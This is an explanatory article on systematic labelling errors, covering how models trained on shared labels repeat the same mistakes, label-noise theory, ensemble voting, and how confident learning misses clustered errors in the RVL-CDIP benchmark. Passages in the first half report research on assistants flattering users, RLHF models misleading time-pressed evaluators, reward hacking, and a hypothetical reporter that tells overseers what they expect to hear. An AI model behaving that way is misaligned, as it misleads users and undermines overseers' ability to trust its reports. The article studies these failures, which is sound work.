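# Systematic labelling errors reproduced by every model trained on the same labels

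## How a supervisor's mistake becomes every model's mistake

Most machine learning models learn from examples that come with an answer, such as a photograph with the name of the animal in it, an email marked as spam, or a pair of replies with a note of which one a reader preferred. People supply many of these answers and other models supply some. Some of the answers are wrong, and some of those errors follow a pattern. Any model that learns the examples well learns the pattern too, so models trained on the same examples tend to give the same wrong answers. Someone who sees only their outputs can't distinguish this from agreement on correct answers.

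Suppose a company pays people to compare answers to programming questions. One question is whether a common Java shortcut for creating a shared object only once is safe when several threads run at the same time. One answer is a firm yes with a tidy code example. The other, which is correct, is a hedged no, because a second thread may pick up a half-built object unless the programmer marks the variable as "volatile". The raters have a few minutes and no background in concurrent programming, so most pick the firm answer, and they do the same on dozens of similar questions. Five teams then each train a model on these comparisons. A developer who asks all five models gets a firm yes from each and reasonably concludes that the shortcut is safe.

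The case is invented, but real raters make similar mistakes. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues showed 12 programmers answers from ChatGPT and from people on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The participants overlooked the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time. When they preferred a wrong answer, they cited its comprehensiveness and articulate language. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, and showed them a model's argument for one of the answers. Even before any training had pushed the model towards persuasive arguments, the evaluators were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

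The rater's choice in the Java case is a *label*, meaning the answer, class, score or preference that training treats as correct for an example. The *supervisor* is the annotator, rater, written rule or other model that supplies the label, and the *student* is the model that learns from it. To call a label wrong, we need to compare it with a *clean label*, which comes from a more reliable process and stands in for the truth. Wen and colleagues had two kinds of clean labels. Three to five people had settled the reading questions without a time limit, and the programs had an average of 34 automatic tests per problem. "Clean" is a matter of degree, because even unhurried readers can share a misreading.

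The developer was using the five models as an *ensemble*, running them all on the same input and treating disagreement between them as a sign of likely error. This is sound practice as long as the models' mistakes are independent. If each model is wrong on one question in ten, independently of the others, all five are wrong together on one question in 100,000. When one model is wrong, at least one other therefore almost always gives a different answer.

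There is evidence that disagreement helps identify wrong answers. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) runs one model along several reasoning paths and compares the answers they reach. In its tests, error rates were typically 40% to 70% when few paths agreed and generally below 15% when all of them did. This only indirectly supports comparing separate models, because the paths all came from one model. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) did compare separate models. It aimed to detect confident errors, where a model is wrong but its own uncertainty doesn't reveal the error, by measuring how improbable the first model's answer is according to a second model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, this measure separated wrong answers from right ones with a score of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty (0.5 is guessing,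 1 is perfect).

Comparing models' answers exposes a mistake only if the models fail on different questions. If five models owe their mistakes to the same labels, all five can give the same wrong answer to the same one question in ten, and the comparison will show no disagreement. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes the general problem. Two models can agree because both are right or because both accept the same falsehood, and a check that looks only for disagreement flags neither case.

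### Random errors and systematic errors

Someone sorting pet photographs into cats and dogs will occasionally hit the wrong key, and nothing in the photograph predicts when. These mistakes are *random label errors*, and with enough photographs a model mostly learns to tell cats from dogs despite them. If the same person has never seen a hairless cat and labels every one "dog", that is a *systematic label error*, a wrong label that recurs on inputs with a recognisable feature. A model can learn "no fur, so dog" as easily as it learns anything true about dogs, and training favours the rule because it improves the model's match with the labels.

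A systematic labelling error differs from a random slip of the finger because the input predicts it. If a supervisor consistently mislabels hairless cats, the model will get nearly all of them wrong, even if they make up a tiny fraction of the photographs and are far fewer than the random slips. The supervisor may make this kind of error despite being very careful.

Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, give an example from the labelling of conversations. Annotators have to decide whether an utterance expresses agreement or merely signals that the listener is following. Many such utterances consist of the word "Yeah", and an annotator can easily have a habit of giving them all the same label. In simulations, Reidsma and Carletta compared random mistakes with the overuse of one label. A small neural network was largely unaffected by the random mistakes,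 and matched the true labels better than its test score suggested. It did learn to overuse the label, though, and where the habit was strong its test score was too high, because the test labels contained the same annotator's mistakes and the network's repetitions of them were counted as correct.

Testing on held-out data won't reveal systematic labelling errors if the held-out labels contain the same errors. Random errors lower the measured accuracy, but a model that reproduces a systematic error is scored as correct. Having several annotators label each item helps only if they have different habits. If they all mislabel "Yeah" in the same way, the usual measures of agreement between annotators will still be high.

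### Three ways to share an error

"The models share their supervisor's mistake" can describe three rather different situations, and the evidence for them is not equally strong.

In the strict case, the models learn from *the same labels*. Several teams download one dataset, or buy one set of comparisons as in the Java example, so each model trains on the same wrong labels. An investigator can identify a wrong label, correct it, retrain, and see whether the mistake goes away.

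Models can also learn from different labels that come from the same annotators or the same guidelines. Datasets often rest on few people. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three collections of language questions written by paid workers. In one of them, OpenBookQA, a single worker had written 24% of the examples, and a language model could recognise that worker's questions from the text alone with fair reliability. When models were tested on questions by OpenBookQA workers who were absent from the training data, accuracy fell by up to 23 percentage points. The models had learned the workers' habits along with the task, mostly habits of phrasing that happened to go with certain answers. The answers themselves could be correct, so the study shows that models can learn annotators' habits but does not show that they learn wrong labels in the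 same way.

Guidelines can cause the same problem even without any individual annotator's habits. If the instructions for sorting mail are to label everything from a bank as "advertising", every conscientious annotator will label fraud warnings that way too. A second team that hires new annotators but gives them the same instructions will produce a new dataset with the same mistake. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) traces biases that researchers had attributed to annotators back to the instructions that dataset creators wrote.

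Finally, models can learn from different labels made by different people who share a human tendency. Sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a user who should be corrected, is mostly an example of this. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found it in all of them. The companies' training procedures differed, but all of them used human judgments, and people generally like to hear that they are right. Sharma and colleagues took the consistency as a hint that sycophancy comes from how such assistants are trained rather than from a quirk of one system. This is weaker evidence than models trained on the same labels can provide, because the assistants had also learned from overlapping web text before any human rated their answers, and some of the shared behaviour may come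 from that text. Sharma and colleagues attribute sycophancy to human preferences only "in part".

Replacing human raters with a model does not necessarily keep the raters' errors out of the models trained on its labels. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) summarises earlier research finding that human and model judges share several biases, and that automatic judges built to mimic people favour longer responses.

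Replacing annotators can correct errors that come from one worker's habit, but not errors that come from a bad guideline. A better guideline may do little about raters' preference for answers that agree with them. Models trained on the same labels should fail on the same items. If the models have different raters who share a tendency, they should fail on the same kind of item but vary more from one question to the next, so comparing their answers should reveal slightly more of the errors.

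### Three places where labels come from

The simplest setting is the classification dataset, where each input belongs to one of a fixed list of classes. Annotators look at an image or a sentence and choose a class according to written guidelines, or a program assigns one by rule. Developers train a model to predict the class on one part of the data and score it on the rest. This setting comes closest to the strict case because many groups train on the same public datasets. Mistakes are also easiest to count here because anyone can look at the image again, which makes clean labels practical to obtain.

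Developers use preference training to turn a language model into an assistant. Raters see two or more responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developers use many such comparisons to train a *reward model*, also called a preference model, which scores a response to a prompt by how much raters would like it. The assistant then produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some developers have a model make some of the comparisons.

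Wen and colleagues distinguish what the developers want, such as a correct program, from what raters approve of when they have ten minutes, and both of these from the reward model's score, which approximates the raters' approval. Their own evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests when checking programs, so a program that worked on simple inputs but failed on large ones would usually be approved. A reward model trained on such verdicts learns to score these faulty programs highly too. Optimisation then searches for high-scoring responses, which ordinary classification does not do, and a response that exploits the raters' weakness scores as well as one that deserves to. As a result, the student can make the mistake more often than it occurred in the labels.

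In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor is a less capable model than its student. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) devised this set-up in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as a stand-in for a future in which people must supervise systems that outperform them. They train a small model on clean labels, have it label new examples, and train a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. They also train a copy of the large model on clean labels to show what it could achieve with a good supervisor. The small model's mistakes are systematic because they come from the limits of its ability, and so depend on the question. The large model could learn to reproduce them, or it could use what it learned in its earlier training on text to answer correctly where its supervisor did not. The experiments measure how far it does the latter.

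### Saying what a human would say

Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, worried about an extreme version of this problem before most of the experiments had been run. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI predicts what the camera will show. The AI's owners add a second part, a "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on answers from people who have watched the video.

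This training could produce two different reporters. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's inferences about the vault into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. On easy scenes, the two give the same answers. If a thief has taken the diamond and fed the camera a false picture, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that all is well.

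Any pattern in the human mistakes makes training favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose people misread the scene in the same way in 50 of 10,000 labelled videos. The human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator fails to match those 50 because it answers correctly. Christiano and colleagues concede that in some sense their approach "requires zero systematic error".

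They thought another problem was harder, however. Even with perfect labels, the two reporters would score equally well, and training might not settle on the honest one. Bad labels seemed more tractable to them. Developers could have a model point out ways the human answer might be wrong, or find the few examples with an outsized influence on the result and relabel them more carefully. If training already favoured the honest reporter, it could also tolerate a few mistakes.

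This is a worst-case thought experiment, and a real model might not represent its supervisor well enough to imitate it. Burns and colleagues raise this as a weakness of their own experiments. Their large models may have lacked the features needed to mimic a small model's mistakes. Future systems will probably represent human behaviour very well, so imitation could be much harder to avoid.

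## Why random label errors average out and systematic ones are learned

In Christiano and colleagues' thought experiment, training favoured the human simulator because it matched more labels than the honest reporter did. An ordinary classifier trained on partly wrong labels likewise learns the rule that matches the most labels, and in simple cases we can count the matches exactly.

### The one-half threshold

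Suppose a two-class task has only one kind of input, such as photographs of hairless cats, and a supervisor labels a share ρ of them "dog" and the rest "cat". Answering "cat" fails to match a share ρ of the labels, and answering "dog" fails to match 1 − ρ. Training favours the answer that matches more labels, so with enough examples the model gives the most common label. If ρ is 0.4, the model answers "cat" and is always right, although 40% of the labels were wrong. Raising ρ to 0.6 makes it answer "dog" every time, so its error rate is 100%, compared with 60% for the labels.

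This calculation doesn't include the error rate over the whole dataset, so a model trained on a dataset with 40% of its labels wrong can be perfect, while one trained on a dataset with only 1% wrong can fail on every hairless cat.

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out the case where every label has the same probability η of being wrong, whatever the input. Their illustration is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from travellers whose luggage has already gone through a search. Now and then the search misses a stash, or turns up contraband that someone else hid in an innocent traveller's bag. Suppose that a rule for spotting smugglers is wrong about a share d of travellers. It disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or when the rule is right and the label wrong:

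disagreement = d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + (1 − 2η)d

As long as η is below one half, the factor 1 − 2η is positive, so a rule with fewer real mistakes also disagrees with fewer labels. The perfect rule disagrees with the fewest, a fraction of exactly η. The official can therefore find the best rule by picking the one that best fits the faulty records.

Training with random label errors takes more data, because the errors multiply the observed gap in accuracy between a good rule and a bad one by 1 − 2η, where η is the fraction of labels that are wrong. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) proves that a number of examples proportional to 1/(1 − 2η)² is enough. With 15% of labels wrong, that is about twice as many as with clean labels. With 40% wrong it is 25 times as many, and with 49% wrong it is 2,500 times as many.

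The threshold also limits the damage. A model with ample data learns the wrong answer for some kind of input only if at least half of that input's labels are wrong, so the share of inputs it gets wrong can be at most twice the share of wrong labels (assuming each input has one correct answer). Diochnos constructs a case close to this limit, in which an attacker who can choose which labels to flip needs to change only slightly more than 5% of them to make the best-fitting rule wrong on 10% of inputs. If the attacker can instead change only a randomly selected set of fewer than half the labels, they can't mislead a learner with enough data, even when free to choose which of those labels to flip. The harm comes from control over where the errors fall, and a well-meaning supervisor with a fixed habit concentrates errors on particular kinds of input, much as the first attacker does.

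### Fifteen per cent against four and a half

Suppose two supervisors each label the same 10,000 photographs of cats and dogs, 500 of which show hairless cats. One flips 15% of the labels at random. The other calls hairless cats dogs nine times in ten and makes no other mistakes, which gives 450 wrong labels, or 4.5% of the total. A model with enough data learns the most common label for each kind of photograph, and a developer tests it on new photographs that the same supervisor has labelled.

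| | Careless supervisor | Careful supervisor with a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in 10,000 | 1,500 | 450 |
| Model's score on the supervisor's labels | 85% | 99.5% |
| Model's true accuracy | 100% | 95% |

The careful supervisor made fewer than a third as many mistakes, but the model trained on those labels was worse. It is even slightly less accurate than the labels (95% against 95.5%), because they call hairless cats dogs nine times in ten and the model does so every time. Testing on the careful supervisor's labels also favours this model. A model that recognised hairless cats correctly would score only 95.5%, four points below the one that gets them all wrong, so a developer who chose the higher-scoring model would keep the mistake.

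### Bias, variance and more models

When labels are numbers, such as marks out of ten for essays, there is no threshold to protect the answer. Write f(x) for the correct mark on essay x, and let the supervisor's marks be off by b(x) on average, with some random scatter around that. If a model predicts the mark c, its expected squared difference from the labels is

(c − f(x) − b(x))² + the variance of the labels

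Only the first term depends on c, and it is zero when c equals f(x) + b(x), so the best fit to the labels is the truth plus the supervisor's average error. If raters give long essays an extra point, the model learns to do the same. It reproduces even a small bias in full, whereas a 10% error rate would leave a two-class classifier's answer unchanged. A reward model falls between these cases because it learns from choices between responses, but its scores reflect how often raters chose each kind. A bias can therefore shift the scores without deciding most of the comparisons.

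No real model reaches the best fit exactly. It learns from a limited sample and usually from a random starting point, so its predictions vary from one training run to the next. Call the variance of this scatter σ²(x), and suppose that M models scatter independently around f(x) + b(x). Averaging their predictions divides the variance by M, which leaves an expected squared error of

b(x)² + σ²(x)/M

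Suppose the bias is one point and the scatter has a standard deviation of two. One model then has an expected squared error of 1 + 4 = 5. Averaging four models lowers it to 2, and averaging a hundred lowers it to 1.04, but no number of models brings it below 1. More training data reduces σ², and averaging more models divides it further, but neither reduces b(x)². Dividing σ² by the number of models is a best case, because models trained on the same labels learn from the same random errors, so their scatter isn't fully independent.

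The same limit holds when developers combine reward models to prevent reward hacking, in which an assistant earns high scores without giving good answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the reward models' errors are unbiased, training against the ensemble approaches the result of training against a perfect reward as more models are added. The hacking persists if the reward models share errors.

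Voting among classifiers follows the same pattern. Suppose five models all learn from the careful supervisor's labels and all call hairless cats dogs. On the other 95% of photographs, each makes a mistake 4% of the time, independently of the rest. A majority vote goes wrong there only if at least three of the five err together:

10 × 0.04³ × 0.96² + 5 × 0.04⁴ × 0.96 + 0.04⁵ ≈ 0.0006

The vote cuts the error on these photographs from 4% to about 0.06%. All five models fail together on hairless cats, so the vote changes nothing there. Over all photographs, a single model is wrong 8.8% of the time and the majority vote is wrong about 5.06% of the time. Almost 99% of the remaining errors are on hairless cats.

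In this example, unanimous agreement is a poor sign that an answer is correct. The five models agree on about 82% of the photographs, and about 6% of these unanimous answers are wrong, compared with 5.06% of all majority answers. Where the models disagree, the majority is right 99.7% of the time. A developer who sends only disputed photographs to a human would therefore be checking mostly photographs that the vote had already labelled correctly. The numbers are invented, and agreement would be more informative if the models made more independent errors or fewer shared ones, but a shared mistake on one photograph in twenty is enough to make unanimous answers less reliable than disputed ones.

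### Uniform, class-conditional and input-dependent errors

Researchers classify label errors by what the error rate depends on. With *uniform* noise, the case Angluin and Laird studied, the rate is constant. With *class-conditional* noise, the rate depends only on the true class. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of annotators who label wolves "husky" at a roughly constant rate, whatever the background or angle of the picture. With *input-dependent* noise, the rate varies with the input, as when a doctor misreads blurry X-rays more often than clear ones.

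Class-conditional noise can be very lopsided and still do little harm. Let p be the true probability that a picture like this one shows a wolf. Annotators label a share α of wolves "husky" and a share β of huskies "wolf". The picture then carries the label "wolf" with probability (1 − α)p + β(1 − p), and a model that follows the commonest label answers "wolf" when

p > (1/2 − β)/(1 − α − β)

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) derives this result, which holds when α and β add up to less than one. If the two rates are equal, the right-hand side is one half and the noise does not change the model's answers. If annotators mislabel 30% of wolves and no huskies, the right-hand side rises to about 0.71. The model still gets every clear picture right, and is wrong only on ambiguous ones where a wolf is between 50% and 71% likely.

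If annotators mislabel 60% of wolves, the right-hand side exceeds one and the model never predicts "wolf". A developer who knows the error rates can still correct this. Clear pictures of wolves are labelled "wolf" 40% of the time and clear pictures of huskies never are, so the developer can classify a picture as a wolf whenever the model gives the label "wolf" a probability above 20%. Natarajan and colleagues achieve the same effect by weighting errors on the two labels differently during training. On one artificial dataset, their methods were more than 88% accurate with 40% of the labels corrupted.

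The repair requires knowing the error rates, which one may not be able to learn from the labels alone. According to *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023), if the error rates are unknown, the noisy data determine the best classifier only when there are two equally common classes. This holds even if one knows how common each class is. A common solution is to assume that the data contain *anchor points*, inputs whose true class is certain, and to estimate the error rates from them. Confident learning, a method for finding wrong labels, also relies on the class-conditional assumption.

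With more than two classes, the correct label only needs to be more common than each wrong one. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise* that with ten classes and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong answers, the best classifier stays the same until 90% of the labels are wrong. If all the errors in a class go to one wrong answer, the limit falls to 50%. Systematic errors are usually concentrated in this way, because a supervisor who mislabels hairless cats tends to give them the same wrong label each time.

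Input-dependent noise isn't always harmful. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved that if the error rate at each input is below one half and the same for both classes, the best classifier stays the same however much the rate varies between inputs. A model trained on labels from a doctor who is wrong about 5% of clear X-rays and 40% of blurry ones can still read both correctly. The guarantee covers only decisions made at a 50% probability threshold. If 20% of labels are wrong, the model gives a case with a true tumour probability of 90% a probability of only 74%, so a hospital that acts only at 90% or above would miss it.

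Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, reached the much more pessimistic conclusion that learning from noisy labels is impossible without clean samples or strong assumptions. The two results are compatible because Im and Grigas require only that the error rates for the two classes add up to less than one at each input. One of the rates can therefore exceed one half, and at those inputs the most common label may be wrong. They also cite other researchers who used a statistical test and found that the errors in real datasets don't fit the class-conditional assumption.

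In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) estimated the unavoidable part of the error, which is essentially the share of inputs whose most common label is wrong. In the worst case, no method that sees only the noisy labels can do much better than ignoring the noise and fitting them. The estimate was for CIFAR-10N, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, labelled by human annotators. In its noisiest version, 40% of the labels are wrong. By comparing a classifier trained on clean labels with one trained on the noisy ones, they estimated that the most common label was wrong for at most 4% of photographs, so most of the annotators' mistakes were of the kind that averages out. A simple classifier trained on the noisy labels was right about 95.7% of the time.

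Where the errors fall can matter more than how many there are. Oyen and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial data and compared several ways of placing wrong labels. Accuracy suffered most when the wrong labels were on the clearest examples, far from the boundary between classes, and it dropped significantly even when only 10% or 20% of labels were wrong. Consistent mistakes on clear cases create a new boundary where there should be none, whereas mistakes on borderline cases shift the existing boundary slightly. A hairless cat is biologically a clear case, so the careful supervisor's habit produces the more damaging type of error.

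### Why the data can't reveal a shared error

No analysis of the labels can reveal an error that every supervisor makes. Suppose the correct answers are f and every supervisor makes the same error h, so the labels are f + h. If the correct answers were instead f + h and the supervisors made no error, the labels would be the same. The inputs would also be the same, and so would the predictions of any model trained on the labels. Any calculation from inputs, labels and predictions must therefore give the same result whether or not the supervisors are wrong.

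In the cat example, the supervisor labels 90% of hairless animals of a certain shape "dog". These animals could be dogs, with 10% of the labels wrong, or cats, with 90% wrong. Angluin and Laird noticed the same ambiguity in 1988. They wrote that when the error rate η is above one half, the data are equally good evidence for the opposite rule with the smaller error rate 1 − η. They avoided the problem by assuming that η is below one half. That assumption is often safe for a supervisor's labels as a whole, but much less so for each kind of input separately.

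If one supervisor's label is f + e₁ and another's is f + e₂, where f is the correct answer, the difference between their labels is e₁ − e₂. The correct answer cancels out, and so does any error common to both. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) describes two possible worlds in which the same two supervisors give the same labels but the correct answers differ. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor in one world and worse in the other. Without clean labels, any method for telling whether the student does better or worse has at least a 50% chance of being wrong in one of the worlds, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

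Choosing between the two readings requires outside information, such as DNA tests on a few of the animals or a reason to distrust the supervisor on this kind of photograph. Li and Cai show that a limited number of clean labels can be enough, because often only a little information is missing.

### When a model doesn't learn the error

So far we have assumed that the model has enough data to treat every kind of input separately and has only the labels to learn from. Real models often don't have that much data. If 5% of photographs show hairless cats, a set of 10,000 contains 500 of them, but a set of 200 contains only ten. From ten examples, a model may not learn the rule "no fur, so dog", and may answer "cat" because the animal has a cat's ears and whiskers. Developers can produce a similar effect on purpose with methods that favour broad patterns over narrow exceptions, such as *regularisation*,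 which penalises complicated rules, and *early stopping*, which ends training before the model has fitted every detail of the labels.

A narrow exception can also be correct. If the supervisor had labelled the hairless cats correctly and most of their features resembled a dog's, the same restraint would make the model misclassify them as dogs. By the identification argument, we can't tell from the labels alone which exceptions the model should ignore.

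Random errors don't always average out in practice, because a large network can memorise individual labels, including the wrong ones. When Zhu and colleagues trained a whole image-recognition network on noisy labels, its accuracy fell as the noise increased. Accuracy fell far less when they used the noisy labels only to fit a simple classifier to features from a network trained without those labels.

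Pretraining gives a model information beyond the labels. If it already represents hairless cats as similar to other cats, a few wrong labels may not be enough to make it separate them. But good features can also make a consistent error easier to learn. A model that represents "hairless cat" as a distinct group needs only one simple rule to call the whole group "dog", and 450 of the 500 labels support that rule. So the supervisor's errors that a capable student filters out depend on both what the student can represent and what it already knows.

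## Finding wrong labels with a model trained on them

Rereading every label in a large dataset can take years, so developers often train a model on the existing labels and recheck only the examples where its prediction conflicts with the label. This works for random errors, because a model with enough data learns the general rule and not the individual slips. It is much less reliable for systematic errors, because a model that has learned the supervisor's mistake predicts the same wrong answer as the label, and the example is not flagged.

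Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set out the best-known method of this kind in *Confident Learning* and released it as a free software package, cleanlab. The method assumes class-conditional noise, which means that annotators may mistake letters for memos more often than memos for letters, but are equally likely to mislabel every letter.

### How confident learning works

A network can memorise the labels it trains on, so its predictions for those examples are weak evidence of whether the labels are right. Confident learning therefore uses held-out predictions. Northcutt and colleagues split a dataset into four parts and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the other three. This gives each example x a probability p_j(x) for every class j, from a model that was not trained on x. The example's *self-confidence* is the probability of its given label.

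Suppose a company has 1,000 letters and 1,000 memos, and its clerks misfile 100 of the letters as memos at random. A fifth of the documents are unclear scans, on which the model is less certain. The held-out predictions might look like this:

| Documents | Number | Label | Probability of "letter" | Probability of "memo" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear letters, filed correctly | 720 | letter | 0.95 | 0.05 |
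| Unclear letters, filed correctly | 180 | letter | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Clear letters, misfiled | 80 | memo | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Unclear letters, misfiled | 20 | memo | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Clear memos | 800 | memo | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Unclear memos | 200 | memo | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The method first sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average self-confidence of the n_j examples that carry label j:

t_j = (1/n_j) × the sum of p_j(x) over all examples labelled j

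Here the threshold is 0.90 for "letter" and about 0.83 for "memo". Each class needs its own threshold because a model may be consistently more confident about one class than another, and a single threshold would then assign too many examples to the class with the higher confidence.

Next, the method builds a table of counts:

C[i][j] = the number of examples labelled i for which p_j(x) ≥ t_j

If an example reaches the threshold for several classes, it counts only towards the most probable one. If it reaches none, it isn't counted. In the document example, the unclear documents reach no threshold, so they aren't counted. Of the documents labelled "letter", 720 count as likely letters. Of those labelled "memo", 800 count as likely memos and 80 as likely letters, which makes those 80 the suspected labelling errors.

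Because some documents have dropped out, the raw counts are too low. Confident learning scales each row up to the number of examples that carry that label, and divides by the size n of the whole dataset to get proportions:

Q[i][j] = (C[i][j] / the sum of row i) × n_i / n

The "memo" row holds 880 counted documents, but 1,100 documents have that label. Scaling up the 80 suspects in proportion gives 80/880 × 1,100 = 100, which is exactly the number of misfiled letters.

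A developer can now remove the 80 suspects, which is the default, or use the estimate of 100 to decide how many documents to remove. In the second case, the developer can remove the 100 documents labelled "memo" with the lowest self-confidence, or the 100 for which the probability of "letter" exceeds that of "memo" by the widest margin. In this example, both rankings select all 100 misfiled letters, including the 20 unclear ones that the default missed. A stricter variant removes only documents that both rankings select. Developers who would rather correct labels than delete documents can use the same rankings to decide what to reread first.

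### When it provably finds every error

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the table of counts identifies every wrong label under certain conditions. In the simplest case, the predictions are ideal, meaning that the predicted probabilities for every example of a class equal the rates at which annotators assign each label to that class. Every letter in the example would get 0.9 for "letter" and 0.1 for "memo". Annotators must also give each class its own label more often than any other label, and they must not give that label to another class at a higher rate.

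Their more realistic theorem allows some error in every prediction, as long as no error moves a probability across its class threshold and no example reaches two thresholds at once. In their example, a dog is labelled "fox". If the ideal probability of "dog" is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.8, the method can tolerate an error of about 0.1 in that probability. The theorem also drops the requirement that a class's own label be its most common one, but no other class may receive that label more often.

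These conditions allow for lopsided mistakes, such as the earlier case of annotators who label 60% of wolves "husky" and no huskies "wolf". With ideal predictions and equal numbers of both animals, the thresholds are 0.4 for "wolf" and 0.85 for "husky". Every wolf gets a probability of 0.4 for "wolf" and 0.6 for "husky", so the mislabelled wolves reach only the "wolf" threshold, and the method flags all of them. Confident learning can therefore find a consistent confusion between two classes, even one that affects most of a class, if every member of that class is equally likely to be mislabelled.

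Their main experiment met this condition by design. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and changed labels at random, at a fixed rate for each pair of classes. With 20% of labels wrong, the default method found 86% to 88% of the errors, and 67% to 70% of the labels it flagged were wrong. With 40% of labels wrong, it found 84% to 91% of the errors, and 77% to 78% of the labels it flagged were wrong.

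They had no complete list of errors for real data, so they checked a random sample of 500 images that the method had flagged in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In 58% of these, they found a wrong label, more than one valid label or a problem with the classes themselves, such as the overlap between "bathtub" and "tub". This check measures how many flags are right, but not how many errors the method missed. The same limit applies to a later study that used confident learning to choose possible errors in ten benchmark test sets.

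### If the misfiled letters share a letterhead

Suppose instead that a clerk believes everything from one company is a memo, so the 100 misfiled letters all carry that company's letterhead. The numbers of letters, memos and errors are the same as before. Each model now trains on about 75 of these letters, all labelled "memo", and learns that the letterhead indicates a memo. It then gives "memo" a probability of 0.95 for the held-out letters from that company.

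The threshold for "memo" rises to about 0.90, and the misfiled letters exceed it. Confident learning therefore counts them with the clear memos, flags nothing, and estimates that no labels are wrong. Ranking the documents by self-confidence doesn't help either, because the misfiled letters score higher than the 200 unclear memos. Someone who started with the lowest-scoring memos would read 200 correctly labelled documents before reaching the first error.

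The clerks still misfile 10% of letters and no memos, so a table of error rates by class would look the same in both cases. But the theorem requires the probability of "memo" to be near 0.1 for every letter, and it is 0.95 for the letters with the letterhead. A model that learned the labels less well and missed the connection with the letterhead would find more of the errors.

The method can even flag correct labels. Suppose the clerk had filed ten more letters from the same company correctly. About 100 of the 110 letters would then be labelled "memo", and the model would give them all a probability of roughly 0.91 for "memo". That is just above the threshold, so confident learning would flag the ten correct labels and none of the wrong ones. A developer who accepted its suggestions would change those ten labels to "memo", and every letter from the company would then be mislabelled.

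### A full review of 400,000 documents

To measure how many errors a detector misses, someone has to check the labels it did not flag. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, did this for the standard benchmark in document classification. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letter, memo, invoice and resume. The pages come from documents that US tobacco companies released because of lawsuits. The original release did not define the categories, so Larson and Leach first wrote their own definitions. Seven volunteer students then spent about two years comparing every page with the criteria for its category, and the project lead rechecked every page they marked as wrong or uncertain.

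The reviewers judged about 10.5% of the labels to be wrong. For 5.2% of pages, none of the 16 categories fitted. Another 3.8% belonged in a different category, and 1.5% fitted two or more. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for resumes to 31.3% for letters. Most of the relabelled letters and invoices belonged in one particular category. Of the 3,878 pages moved from "letter" to another category, 84% were memos, and of the 2,129 moved from "invoice", 87% were budgets.

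Larson and Leach then tested confident learning on the 40,000 test pages, using eleven kinds of model trained on the original labels. The review had found that 11.8% of these pages had wrong or unsure labels. Confident learning's estimates ranged from 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the model. The following table shows the share of the 4,719 wrong or unsure labels found by each method of selecting suspect labels.

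| How the suspects were selected | Share of wrong or unsure labels found |
|---|---|
| Confident learning, default settings | 10.5% to 22.8% |
| Three other confident-learning filters | 8.6% to 25.4% |
| Every page where the model's top prediction differs from the label | 23.5% to 38.4% |
| The 4,719 pages with the lowest label-quality score | 34.5% to 40.0% |

Still, between 40% and 57% of the pages that the default method flagged had a wrong or unsure label, compared with 11.8% of all test pages. The flags would therefore help a team that only wanted to correct some errors with little effort, but the estimated error rate would badly mislead a team that used it to decide whether the dataset was good enough.

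Simply comparing predictions with labels helps explain the result. Even for the model that did best on this measure, the top prediction matched the given label on more than 61% of the wrong or unsure pages, so most of these pages had no open disagreement for any threshold to detect. Confident learning's more cautious thresholds also lowered its yield further.

Letters had the highest error rate, and confident learning found only 12.3% of the wrong labels among them. It flagged 5.6% of the pages labelled "letter", while the reviewers marked 30.7% as wrong or unsure. It found the smallest share of wrong labels among emails, at 5.1%, and the largest among presentations, at 40.2%.

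More accurate classifiers did not necessarily find more label errors. LayoutLMv3, which uses a page's words, layout and image, matched the original test labels most often of the eleven models (94.8%), but it found the smallest share of the errors (10.5%) and gave the lowest estimate of the error rate (2.0%). The share of errors found did not fall consistently as accuracy rose, since BERT, a text model with 92.3% accuracy, found 22.5%.

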